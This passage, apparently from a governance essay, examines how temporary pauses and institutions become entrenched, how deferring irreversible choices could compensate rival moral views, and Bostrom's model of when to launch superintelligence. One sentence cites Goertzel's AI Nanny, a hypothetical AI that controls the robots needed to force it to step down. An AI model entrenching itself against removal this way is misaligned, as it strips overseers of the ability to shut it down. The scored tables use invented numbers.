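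That possibility is why Ord prefers soft constraints, which a large majority could amend, to strict ones such as a fixed budget of existential risk for all future centuries. This partly answers Stocker, because a world agency with an amendable charter settles less than a permanent one. It doesn't fully answer Hanson, who worries about the large majority requirement itself. When ending an arrangement takes a large majority, a minority that has grown used to it can keep it going.

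### Lock-in escape velocity and the renewable pause

Soft constraints can also harden over time. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short hold on power turns into an endless one. Suppose a world government forms and its leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. In that time, they make it very likely that they can stay for 20 more. They use those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. After ten rounds, they would have ruled for 10,230 years.

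Leaders who first secure 10 years in power, and then use each period to secure one twice as long, need only ten successes in a row to stay for more than 10,000 years. If each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success, they have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting that long. Leaders who had to renew their position every 10 years, with the same chance each time, would need 1,023 successes in a row and would have practically no chance. The danger therefore comes from using each period to secure a longer one, which a government that merely keeps winning elections does not do.

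MacAskill thinks control can become more extensive as well as last longer. A group might first secure only its own position and later fix particular laws or values. Or the whole world might commit to a minimal set of norms that gradually leads to much fuller lock-in, without anyone planning it. This possibility is troublesome for Ord, whose constraints are meant to be a minimal set. MacAskill adds that the point of no return could come well before anybody has the means to rule indefinitely. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists several such means that people may develop within our lifetimes, including institutions enforced by advanced AI and the first immortal beings. Goertzel's AI Nanny illustrates the problem, since it would have to give up power within 200 years but would control the robots needed to force it to step down.

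MacAskill hopes that people can use a similar process to gain time for reflection. In his example, the leading country pauses frontier AI development for one month as AI begins to rapidly speed up its own progress. Its leaders might then decide they need another month, and then a few more. A one-month pause is much easier to achieve than a ban lasting decades, and the country might manage it alone without losing its lead. Its leaders would also make each decision with current information and help from better AI than anyone has today. Reflection could be extended in the same way, because leaders who reflect a little may realise they need to reflect much more.

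Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's post, pointed out that one of its other examples looks like lock-in. In that example, a global convention adopts a constitution for a year and then renegotiates it, and the world could end up binding itself for longer and longer periods. Another commenter, OscarD, worried that people who want fast AI progress may see the short pause as a slippery slope to a very long one, and that telling them about the plan to renew it will make them harder to win over. He did not think this was a reason to hide the plan.

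Both processes work through renewal, but Watts also noticed a difference. The rulers in the first example want power throughout, and each period gives them more of it. During a pause, people's motives can change, and the pause will lengthen only if they find that the benefits of further thought outweigh the drawbacks, though they could equally find the opposite.

A renewable pause can turn into lock-in if it strengthens the people who want to renew it. An agency that polices the pause would gain staff, budgets and information about AI companies. Some of those companies might lose their investors and then their influence. After two years, the government might renew the pause because nobody was left to argue against it. To tell a renewable pause from creeping lock-in, people should check whether its opponents can still win the next vote and whether someone other than the enforcers decides on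 renewal.

Renewal is also an unreliable way to sustain a very long deferral. If people have to renew it every 20 years and each renewal has a 99 per cent chance of success, the deferral has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 10,000.

### Reauthorization clauses

A reauthorization clause ends a law or institution at a set point unless people renew it. Forethought recommends these clauses for all major new laws and institutions, especially on questions nobody is yet wise enough to decide well, such as rights for AI systems or the use of resources in space. The clause could take effect after 20 years, or after computers have performed a certain amount of computation. Measuring by computation makes sense if AI might squeeze a century of change into a few years, because a law would be badly out of date long before 20 years had passed.

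In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He got the number from mortality tables, which suggested that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years. After that, most of the people bound by a law would have had no say in it. By the same reasoning, laws could last much longer if medicine greatly extended life.

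Jefferson also considered the reply that later generations can repeal a law they dislike. He thought the power to repeal was much weaker than automatic expiry, because factions, bribery and the difficulty of assembling the people would get in the way. Madison objected that property would lose value as the expiry date approached, since nobody would know which rights would survive, and that a government that kept ending would lose the respect that comes with age. His first point is a serious problem for a hybrid plan, because few people would build a vaccine factory to serve an agency that might be closed in two years.

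Expiry dates have often failed to end measures in practice:

| Measure | Start | Original limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British income tax, in its modern form | 1842 | Three years | Parliament has kept renewing it, and now does so every year |
| Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act | 1974 | Six months | Parliament renewed or re-enacted it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001 |
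| US national emergency over Iran | 1979 | One year at a time | Every president since has renewed it |
| Sixteen surveillance provisions of the US Patriot Act | 2001 | End of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 |

Income tax lasted because governments came to depend on the money, so nobody expects the yearly vote to fail. The emergency over Iran lasts because a president can renew it with a notice, while Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end it over a president's veto. The minority veto that Hanson fears therefore already exists. Expiry dates partly worked in the Patriot Act, where two provisions did lapse, though more than 18 years after Congress passed them.

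The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a rule for this problem in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After an attack, the executive could act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then approve emergency powers by a simple majority for two or three months. The first two-month extension would need 60 per cent of the votes, the second 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. At that stage, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency by voting against an extension. South Africa's constitution has a milder rule, in which a simple majority can extend a state of emergency once and later extensions need 60 per cent.

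Ackerman's 80 per cent rule would have ended Britain's terrorism law, because Labour, then the main opposition party, voted against renewing it for much of the 1980s and early 1990s. A supporter of the law would say that this would have been too early, since the IRA's bombing campaign was still going on.

Requiring growing majorities for renewal would be dangerous for the deferred list. Suppose governments banned interstellar probes under this rule. As soon as a fifth of the votes went against the ban, somebody could launch a probe that nobody would ever catch. A new vote can restore police powers that lapse, but it might come too late to stop a probe. So powers on the urgent list should expire unless a growing majority renews them, while bans on irreversible choices should stay in force until a large majority lifts them. Hanson's worry still applies to those bans, but designers can reduce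 it by keeping them few and narrow and by setting the majority needed to lift them well short of unanimity.

### Interim agreements that ended

Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began with temporary rules that its members later replaced. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, describe how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. The United States had a large technological lead and got 60.1 per cent of the votes, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the agreement of members holding another 12.5 per cent. The United States promised to negotiate definitive terms later in return for quick and favourable ones at the start.

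Those talks began in 1969 and produced agreements that took effect in 1973. These capped the American vote at 40 per cent and required Comsat, the American company that had managed the system, to hand over management by 1979. The United States had expected to lose influence and accepted this, partly because it needed its partners throughout. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a global network required ground stations in other countries.

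The interim terms still shaped the final ones. They required the definitive agreements to keep the principle of a single global system open to all states and to protect the members' investments. The final *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* commits the organisation to "continue and carry forward on a definitive basis" the existing system. But members loosened the single-system principle by adding a procedure for setting up separate networks.

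Forethought's *AGI and World Government* proposes something similar for the first project to build artificial general intelligence, which might grow into a world government. The project's members would start with an explicitly interim arrangement that has an end date, and settle the final one later. But a project with such powerful technology might no longer need its partners by then. The partners would need lasting leverage, such as control of essential parts of the computer chip supply chain.

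South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 placed tighter limits on its replacement. The parties negotiating the end of apartheid had not yet faced an election open to all South Africans, so they had a weak claim to write a permanent constitution. But the white minority government would not hand over power without guarantees. The parties agreed on 34 principles that any final constitution had to follow, and left the rest to an assembly elected in April 1994. The assembly had two years to pass a text by a two-thirds majority. If it failed, the rules allowed for a referendum and then a new election, so no party could keep the interim constitution in force just by refusing to agree.

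A new Constitutional Court checked the result and, in September 1996, rejected the assembly's first text, partly because it gave the provinces substantially less power than the principles required. The assembly revised the text, the court approved it in December, and it took effect in February 1997. Once the court had approved the text, nobody could challenge it in court for breaking the principles.

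This is the closest real case to what a hybrid plan needs. People who could not claim to speak for everyone settled a few matters, left the rest to a body better placed to decide them, set a deadline and appointed a judge. The 34 principles bound voters who had never approved them, but only while the assembly was writing the constitution. The deadline also had force because millions of people wanted the transition to succeed. A world assembly would have no national court or police behind it, so a powerful country that lost a ruling could probably ignore it.

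### Which urgent measures entrench least

Measures are least likely to become entrenched when their task can be completed. The campaign to eradicate smallpox needed people to search villages and vaccinate contacts, but it had no reason to continue once the disease was gone. Stockpiles of protective equipment are also easy to end, because a later government can let them run down without anyone's permission. Most urgent measures, however, depend on continued funding, monitoring or prohibitions.

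A welfare floor creates millions of dependants who will resist losing it, but this form of entrenchment is fairly harmless. The recipients do not gain control over anyone else, and voters can still change the tax system, the government or the size of the payment. Recipients can also fail to keep a benefit. In 2021 the United States raised its child tax credit for one year and paid much of it monthly. Congress let the increase lapse, and child poverty on the Census Bureau's broader measure rose from 5.2 per cent in 2021 to 12.4 per cent in 2022, although other pandemic aid ended as well. Expiry dates are useful against emergency powers, but they can also end measures meant to protect people while irreversible choices are deferred. A welfare floor should therefore probably have no expiry date, or a very distant one.

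Monitoring systems are the most dangerous of the common urgent measures. The people who run one learn about its critics, and officials keep finding new uses for the information. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 as a wartime measure and kept them until 1952, nearly seven years after the war, partly because the police were used to asking for them. Britain was a democracy, and a public backlash helped end the scheme. A government that used such a system against its opponents could start the sequence of 10, 20 and 40 years.

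Prohibitions fall between the two. A ban usually leaves people who want it lifted, and they keep up the pressure. The United States banned alcohol in its constitution in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, because millions of people wanted to drink. Bans that affect few people can last much longer. The International Whaling Commission's pause on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s, with a review due by 1990. It is still in force, and lifting it would take three-quarters of the votes. Japan, which wanted to resume commercial whaling, left the commission in 2019. A ban also becomes more entrenched if enforcing it takes a lot of monitoring. Countries can see a rocket launch from a long way off, but checking that nobody is breeding a dangerous virus means looking inside laboratories.

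The laboratory agency combines a prohibition with a monitoring system, so it needs the strictest limits. Governments could give it an interim charter of ten years, confine its inspections to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and let a court order it to delete any other records. Each renewal would require a larger majority of member states than the last, and the inspectors would have no vote. Supporters of the agency would object that a minority could then close it just as the technology became more dangerous. Governments could partly address this by putting the ban on making such pathogens in a separate treaty with no expiry date. The ban would then remain in force if the agency closed, but without inspections it would stop only those willing to obey it.

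## What it would mean to compensate a view for delay

Even if every urgent measure stays temporary, a hybrid plan postpones things that some people want now. Supporters reply that the urgent measures make up for the delay. To judge that reply, we need to know what would make up for a moral view's loss and which alternative to measure the loss against.

### People and views

If a government demolishes a house to build a railway, it can pay the owner enough to buy another house she likes as much. The loss was hers, so a benefit to her can make up for it.

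A plan sets back a moral view when it makes the world worse by that view's standard. Suppose a woman thinks that reducing suffering matters most, and a plan leaves a million more hens in cages. Giving her £10,000 would not improve the world by her standard unless she spent it on reducing suffering. Freeing a million hens elsewhere would improve it, even if she never found out.

A plan can compensate a view without compensating the people who lose. Say a man dies of a disease that faster research would have cured, while the urgent list saves two children from malaria. On a view that adds up the welfare of everyone now alive, the children's gain outweighs his loss, but he has received nothing. People who think each person has a separate claim, which benefits to others cannot cancel, would not count this as compensation.

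There are two reasons to compensate a view for delay. The people who hold it may refuse to join a plan that ignores what they value, or break it later. The view may also be correct, and then a loss by its standard is a real loss. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. That seems right, but neither reason depends on fairness to the view itself.

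### Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks

Economists have tests for whether a change makes up for the losses it causes. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The weaker Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, requires only that the winners could pay the losers enough to leave nobody worse off and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay.

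Suppose a new road saves drivers time worth £50 million and costs residents £10 million in noise. It passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if the residents get nothing. If a toll on drivers funds a £12 million payment to the residents, the road becomes a Pareto improvement. Passing the Kaldor-Hicks test therefore means only that compensation is possible, and residents kept awake by the noise have good reason to ask for the money.

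Both tests work for moral views, but people can't transfer moral value from one view to another. They have to transfer something real, such as a budget or a promise, that makes the world better by the losing view's standard.

### A scored example

We can call the poverty-and-pandemics plan the basic hybrid. One alternative is to settle everything now, by developing the most powerful technology as fast as possible and making the irreversible choices without further thought. Another is to wait on everything and start no new urgent work. A third, the enlarged hybrid, adds a crash programme of medical research, including research on ageing, to the basic hybrid.

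The table gives each plan a score on the present-people view, the suffering-focused view and a long-run view, which gives the most weight to how the whole future goes. Each view has its own scale from 0 to 100, and the numbers are invented.

| View | Settle everything now | Wait on everything | Basic hybrid | Enlarged hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present people | 60 | 20 | 45 | 62 |
| Suffering-focused | 10 | 30 | 40 | 38 |
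| Long-run | 50 | 90 | 88 | 80 |

Compared with waiting, the basic hybrid scores 25 points higher on the present-people view and 10 higher on the suffering-focused view, but 2 lower on the long-run view, so it narrowly fails to be a Pareto improvement. The long-run loss might come from new agencies that prove hard to close. Someone who expected more from pandemic prevention could reasonably score the hybrid above waiting on that view too, which would make it a Pareto improvement.

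Compared with settling everything now, the basic hybrid gains 30 on the suffering-focused view and 38 on the long-run view. But it loses 15 on the present-people view, because holding back settlement also holds back some of the technology that would help people alive today.

The enlarged hybrid removes that loss. It gains 2, 28 and 30 over settling now, so it is a Pareto improvement on that option. But it loses 10 on the long-run view compared with waiting, because faster research leaves less time for safety and longer lives could help rulers keep power. Whether it compensates every view therefore depends on the baseline. To avoid a loss against either baseline, a plan would have to score at least 60, 30 and 90, and none of these plans does.

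Adding up the scores doesn't show which option is better, because nothing makes a point on one scale equal to a point on another. The basic hybrid totals 173 and waiting totals 140, but if each long-run point were worth 20 of the others, waiting would lead by 1,850 to 1,845.

### Paying through moral trade

People with different moral views can sometimes make a deal that improves the world by both their standards. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who cares mostly about animals, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat for convenience. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each gives up something they value less for something they value more, and they don't have to agree on how a hen's suffering compares with a child's hunger. Pelc (2025) describes what each side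 gains as a closer fit between the other's behaviour and its own beliefs.

Ord shows that even direct opponents can trade. In his example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign against them. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead. Campaigners for and against early space settlement could likewise agree to give part of their budgets to malaria prevention.

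A trade could also make up for the long-run view's small loss under the basic hybrid compared with waiting. Suppose governments moved some of the poverty budget into pandemic prevention, and the scores became 41, 40 and 91. Every view would then do better than under waiting, by 21, 10 and 1. The basic hybrid passes the Kaldor-Hicks test against waiting because this transfer is possible, but it compensates the long-run view only if governments actually move the money.

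Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, which he divides into two kinds. One is factual trust, or confidence that the other side is keeping its promise. He suggests that people check on each other regularly, or deposit money that they forfeit if they cheat. Regular checks suit Victoria and Paul because either of them can stop at any time. In a hybrid plan, checks would protect only one side. If rich countries stopped paying for poverty relief, other countries could resume their space programmes. But if somebody launched an interstellar probe, ending the payments would not bring it back, so the deposit would have to be very large.

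Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing anyway. Victoria needs to believe that Paul would not have given up meat without their deal. In a hybrid plan, poverty relief that governments had already budgeted for does not compensate for delay, because people would have received it anyway. Nobody can observe what governments would otherwise have done, and guesses about it get worse over decades. Ord says short deals between people who know each other are the easiest to trust, but a long reflection would last much longer and involve many people who don't know each other.

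A trade can also hurt people outside it. If supporters of the present-people and long-run views agreed on the enlarged hybrid instead of settling now, both would gain. But anyone with the suffering-focused view would prefer the basic hybrid, which scores 2 points higher on that view.

### Which baseline is fair

Victoria and Paul have an obvious baseline: how they would live without the deal. Ord notes that a single person who is unsure which moral theory is correct has no such default. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) meet this problem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, which treats moral theories as negotiators. Their model needs a "disagreement point", the outcome if the negotiators fail to agree. Because the theories bargain only metaphorically, no fact determines that outcome, and somebody has to choose it.

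The model uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash. If dᵢ is the score of view *i* at the disagreement point, the rule selects the plan *a* with the largest value of

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

where uᵢ(a) is the plan's score on view *i* and pᵢ is the probability that the view is correct. The rule excludes any plan that leaves a view below its disagreement score. When the views are equally probable, as they are below, it is enough to multiply the gains.

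Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points. One gives each view its lowest available score, which they call the anti-utopia point. Another is the "random dictator", in which someone draws a view by lot, according to its probability, and follows its favourite plan. They also mention "doing nothing". With the four plans in the example, leaving out lotteries between plans, the choice makes a large difference:

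| Disagreement point | Present people | Suffering-focused | Long-run | Plan that the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait on everything | 20 | 30 | 90 | Wait on everything |
| Settle everything now | 60 | 10 | 50 | Enlarged hybrid |
| Lowest scores among all four plans | 20 | 10 | 50 | Enlarged hybrid |
| Lowest scores, leaving out settling now | 20 | 30 | 80 | Basic hybrid |
| Random dictator | 42.3 | 36 | 86 | Basic hybrid |

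If we measure gains from each view's lowest score among all four plans, the basic hybrid's gains multiply to 25 × 30 × 38 = 28,500 and the enlarged hybrid's to 42 × 28 × 30 = 35,280, so the rule selects the enlarged hybrid. But settling now is worse than the enlarged hybrid on every view, so nobody should choose it, and it is strange that including it changes the result. In a similar example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker receives a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals, which neither of his moral views supports. The proposal should not change how he chooses between the other applications. This is a reason to leave out any plan that is worse than another on every view, and the rule then selects the basic hybrid.

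Using waiting as the baseline favors supporters of the long-run view, because it lets them object to every other plan in the example. They could argue that nobody has the right to make permanent choices for everyone, so they are owed the wait. But people who die during the wait also lose something permanently, so supporters of the present-people view can object to waiting on the same grounds.

Settling now is a realistic baseline for compensation. If talks fail, some countries probably will press ahead, and no country has much reason to sign a treaty that leaves it worse off than no treaty. But this baseline rewards recklessness. Ord worries that someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, a government might start building a probe to get a better deal for cancelling it.

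The random dictator baseline looks fairer, because it depends on how likely each view is to be correct and not on who has rockets. But an extreme proposal can improve one side's bargaining position even if nobody adopts it. Suppose somebody proposes a new plan that scores 70, 0 and 0. It becomes the favourite on the present-people view and moves the random dictator scores to 45, about 23 and about 59. The basic hybrid now offers no gain on the present-people view, so the rule selects the enlarged hybrid.

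In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose a baseline in which each view controls a share of the resources equal to its probability. They imagine a donor, Jane, torn between wanting more births and wanting fewer. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel and both views score 0. If she gives it all to malaria prevention, both score 3. Her views would therefore "agree" to fund malaria prevention.

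This baseline is attractive for dividing a budget, but it does not work well for irreversible choices. A third of the world's money might be enough to launch an interstellar probe, so supporters of settlement could act alone and the deferral would fail. For choices that people cannot split, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest other methods, such as giving each view a lottery ticket or following the option most likely to win the lottery.

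Results also depend on whether people bargain over one choice at a time or over a whole package. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone with two decisions, one about killing one person to save two and one about a charitable gift. The stakes are far higher for the gift under one of her moral theories, and far higher for the killing under the other. If she takes the decisions separately, the rule is to toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she should follow each theory on the decision where its stakes are higher. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this difference as a problem, because people can rarely consider all their decisions at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should bargain over whatever she is able to decide now. This is a reason to negotiate a hybrid plan's urgent and deferred lists together, since supporters of the long-run view can then accept more medical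 research in return for a firmer ban on probes.

No baseline here is fair in every respect. A forecast of what governments would otherwise do helps predict whether they will sign. A baseline that ignores who has the power to act alone seems better for judging whether the terms are just. Anyone who claims that a plan compensates a view should state which baseline they mean.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt at first tentatively preferred maximising expected value to bargaining. In the 2024 journal version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they called it an open question whether bargaining or one version of the expected-value approach is better.

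### Why philosophers dispute comparisons across theories

If people knew what a point on one view's scale was worth on another's, they could add up the gains and losses and would not need a bargaining rule. Many philosophers doubt that such a conversion exists. Suppose a policy would quadruple the population and halve average wellbeing. Total utilitarians, who want the largest sum of wellbeing, must accept it because the sum doubles. Average utilitarians, who want the highest average, must reject it. Neither theory settles whether rejecting the policy is a worse mistake on the total view than accepting it is on the average view.

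One way to compare total and average utilitarianism is to pick a case where they agree and match their scales there. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that the choice of case determines which theory dominates. If the scales match in a world with one person, total utilitarianism dominates almost every real decision, because billions of people are at stake. If they match in a world with vastly more people than ours, average utilitarianism dominates.

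Giving every theory the same top and bottom score, like the 0 to 100 scales in the example, does not solve the problem either. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism and gives 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door looking for her family. Under the common scale, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is far below 1 per cent. They prefer to equalise how widely each theory's scores spread around their average. But Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this method, like others that avoid direct comparison, can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation on every theory the person takes seriously.

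Tarsney (2018) takes a middle position in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, arguing that people can make precise comparisons within groups of theories that share enough principles. For example, two people who agree on how bad human pain is and disagree only about whether fish feel any could use human pain as a common unit. This would help with some disputes about the urgent list, but much less with a dispute between the present-people view and a view based on rights.

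Nash's rule avoids this problem. Multiplying every long-run score in the example by 20 also multiplies every plan's product by 20, so the ranking stays the same. The drawback is that the rule cannot account for the possibility that more is at stake overall on the long-run view, which supporters of that view would say is what matters most.

### Interim injunctions

English courts deal with a smaller version of this problem when someone asks for a delay before a trial. A drug company may claim that a rival's product infringes its patent and ask a judge for an interim injunction, an order that keeps the product off the market until the trial. To get one, the company must usually promise to pay for the rival's losses if the company later loses the case. In *Watson's Dairies v A G Lambert & Partners & Ors*, a High Court judge called this promise "the price of any injunction". In 2025 Glenmark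 agreed not to market a drug until a judge had ruled on AstraZeneca's request for an injunction, and AstraZeneca promised damages in return, according to the judgment in *AstraZeneca AB Anr V Glenmark Pharmaceuticals Europe Limited*.

The promise is useful because the judge does not yet know who is right. Lord Diplock explained, in a passage reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, that the promise helps the court avoid giving an opinion on the merits before the full hearing. Hybrid plans have a similar purpose. The urgent list is part of what supporters of delay offer in exchange for the wait.

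The analogy is limited because a trial ends with a verdict, and no court will rule on which moral view is correct. A hybrid plan also has to compensate the delayed view from the start, before anybody knows whether the delay was justified, whereas a company pays damages only if it loses.

The analogy fails where the harm is death. A company that a court keeps off the market for a year can recover its lost profits. Someone who dies during a delay cannot receive anything, even if the urgent list saves enough other lives to make up the loss on the present-people view. 8 New Square's *Interim Injunctions Finding The Balance* describes the test that courts use. A judge asks whether damages would be an adequate remedy for the party that has to wait and, if that is doubtful, weighs the harm of acting against the harm of waiting. Ministers would have to do the same with the gene drive against malaria.

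## Which views the urgent measures compensate

People who object to waiting usually want to press ahead, so the natural way to judge whether a hybrid plan compensates them is to compare it with pressing ahead. If the plan defers only interstellar settlement and a permanent world constitution, a modest programme of poverty relief would more than compensate people now alive. Their loss is much larger if the plan also delays advanced AI and the medicine it might bring.

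### What people now alive stand to lose

Bostrom's 2026 working paper contains the most detailed estimate of this loss. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that constant risk, a person would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

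Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. Even at a 90 per cent risk, people could expect 140 more years on average, three and a half times as many as they have now.

This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent, so anyone who doubts that AI would cure ageing should accept much less risk. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out possibilities such as copying a mind onto a computer. The blog post *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) mentions another possibility, that faster computation could let people experience more years of life in each calendar year.

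Most people who want to delay superintelligence do not want to delay it for ever, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting. In this version, researchers remove a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while 1 person in 40 dies each year from ordinary causes. The best delay depends on how risky an immediate launch would be and how fast the risk falls:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
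|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

People don't need to wait long if safety work goes very fast, and unless the risk is extreme, they gain little by waiting if it goes very slowly. The longest delays make sense when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but steady.

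Some changes to the model lengthen the wait. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the year before, distant centuries of life count for little. For a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay then rises from nothing to 29 years. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch immediately.

Nothing here supports a long reflection on behalf of people now alive, since hardly any of them would live to see it end.

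### What medicine during the wait could repay

A hybrid plan might try to compensate people now alive by improving medicine while AI is delayed. Bostrom does not apply his model to urgent measures, but his first formula can be used to estimate the effect of better medicine. If medicine raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 100, the threshold would fall only from 97 to about 93 per cent, because 100 years is still a small fraction of 1,400. It would fall to 50 per cent only if people could expect to live another 700 years without superintelligence.

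This comparison with never launching makes the urgent list look almost worthless to people now alive, but better medicine makes much more difference to how long they would want to wait. In Bostrom's example, a breakthrough cuts age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying than they now face in 10.

Rearranging his timing formula shows how this works. People now alive do best to launch when the risk has fallen to

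(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate during the wait, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the speed at which safety work lowers the risk. When researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105. Bostrom's formula then gives these results for a system that starts with a 50 per cent risk. Only the 9.4 years in the first row appears in his paper:

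| Average remaining life during the wait | Launch when the risk falls to | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 100 years | 8.0% | 17.3 years |
| 600 years | 0.9% | 38.2 years |

With the better medicine in the second row, people now alive would wait almost twice as long and then face less than half the risk. About 16 per cent of them would die during the wait, compared with 21 per cent in the shorter wait without the medicine. This would compensate them for the delay, but it assumes that the medicine arrives on the first day. Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly even with fairly advanced AI, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

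The basic poverty-and-pandemics plan would provide very little of this. Ending malaria would prevent only about 1 in 100 of the world's deaths, and most people die of age-related diseases. Lifting people out of poverty also barely changes the result in Bostrom's undiscounted model, because 40 years, even much better ones, are few compared with 1,400. A plan that defers advanced AI therefore needs a large programme of ageing research to come close to compensating people now alive.

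The programme still might not satisfy all of them. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. An 85-year-old is unlikely to live through a 17-year wait, so a treatment that arrives in year 15 would probably come too late for her, though it may save her grandchildren. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for the sake of the young, while the young may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents.

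### Badly run pauses

All of these figures assume that researchers use the time well. If a nine-year pause brought no safety progress, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during it and the rest would face the same risk as before. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause when it would help. Developers may move to countries that take less care, or governments may exempt military projects, which get less public scrutiny. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI training stops, AI may advance suddenly once the pause ends.

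Enforcing a pause may take a strong control apparatus, which could push the world towards totalitarianism. The pause could also last much too long. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. If the people who decide are always healthy and middle-aged, each generation will have its own reason to wait another few decades.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely these possibilities are. He also accepts that a campaign for a pause might help safety even if it failed, by attracting more money to safety research. But the possibilities matter for compensation, because people now alive lose years of life to a pause whether or not it makes AI safer. The pause's designers could therefore promise them that it will end unless independent reviewers find that safety research is making progress.

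### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts almost nothing except the length and quality of people's own lives. Many people alive today care about future generations, and Häggström says he is one of them. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He admits that putting people's real preferences into a model like Bostrom's would be very hard.

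Even a small concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose a risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. People who care only about their own life expectancy would launch after about 9 years, when the risk was still 32 per cent, and could expect to live 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they could wait about 22 years and halve the risk to about 16 per cent.

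A critic of the paper raised a different problem. Bostrom notes that his probability of universal death could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years per person, more than the 40 they would otherwise expect, so this launch would also raise life expectancy. Most people would call it monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about the future should think a 97 per cent chance of extinction is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody, whereas the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants.

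Bostrom replied that the model is meant to show when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that people might reasonably distinguish killing part of the population from allowing technology to progress, and that a lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. His first answer is right, but it means that people cannot treat the 97 per cent figure as an acceptable risk. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing, since developers who launch a system that kills everyone have done more than allow those deaths.

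Häggström also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks developers should have the informed agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. This seems right for a decision that could kill everyone. But a government that bans superintelligence for decades also makes a life-and-death choice for people who have not agreed to it, so it should have to ask them too.

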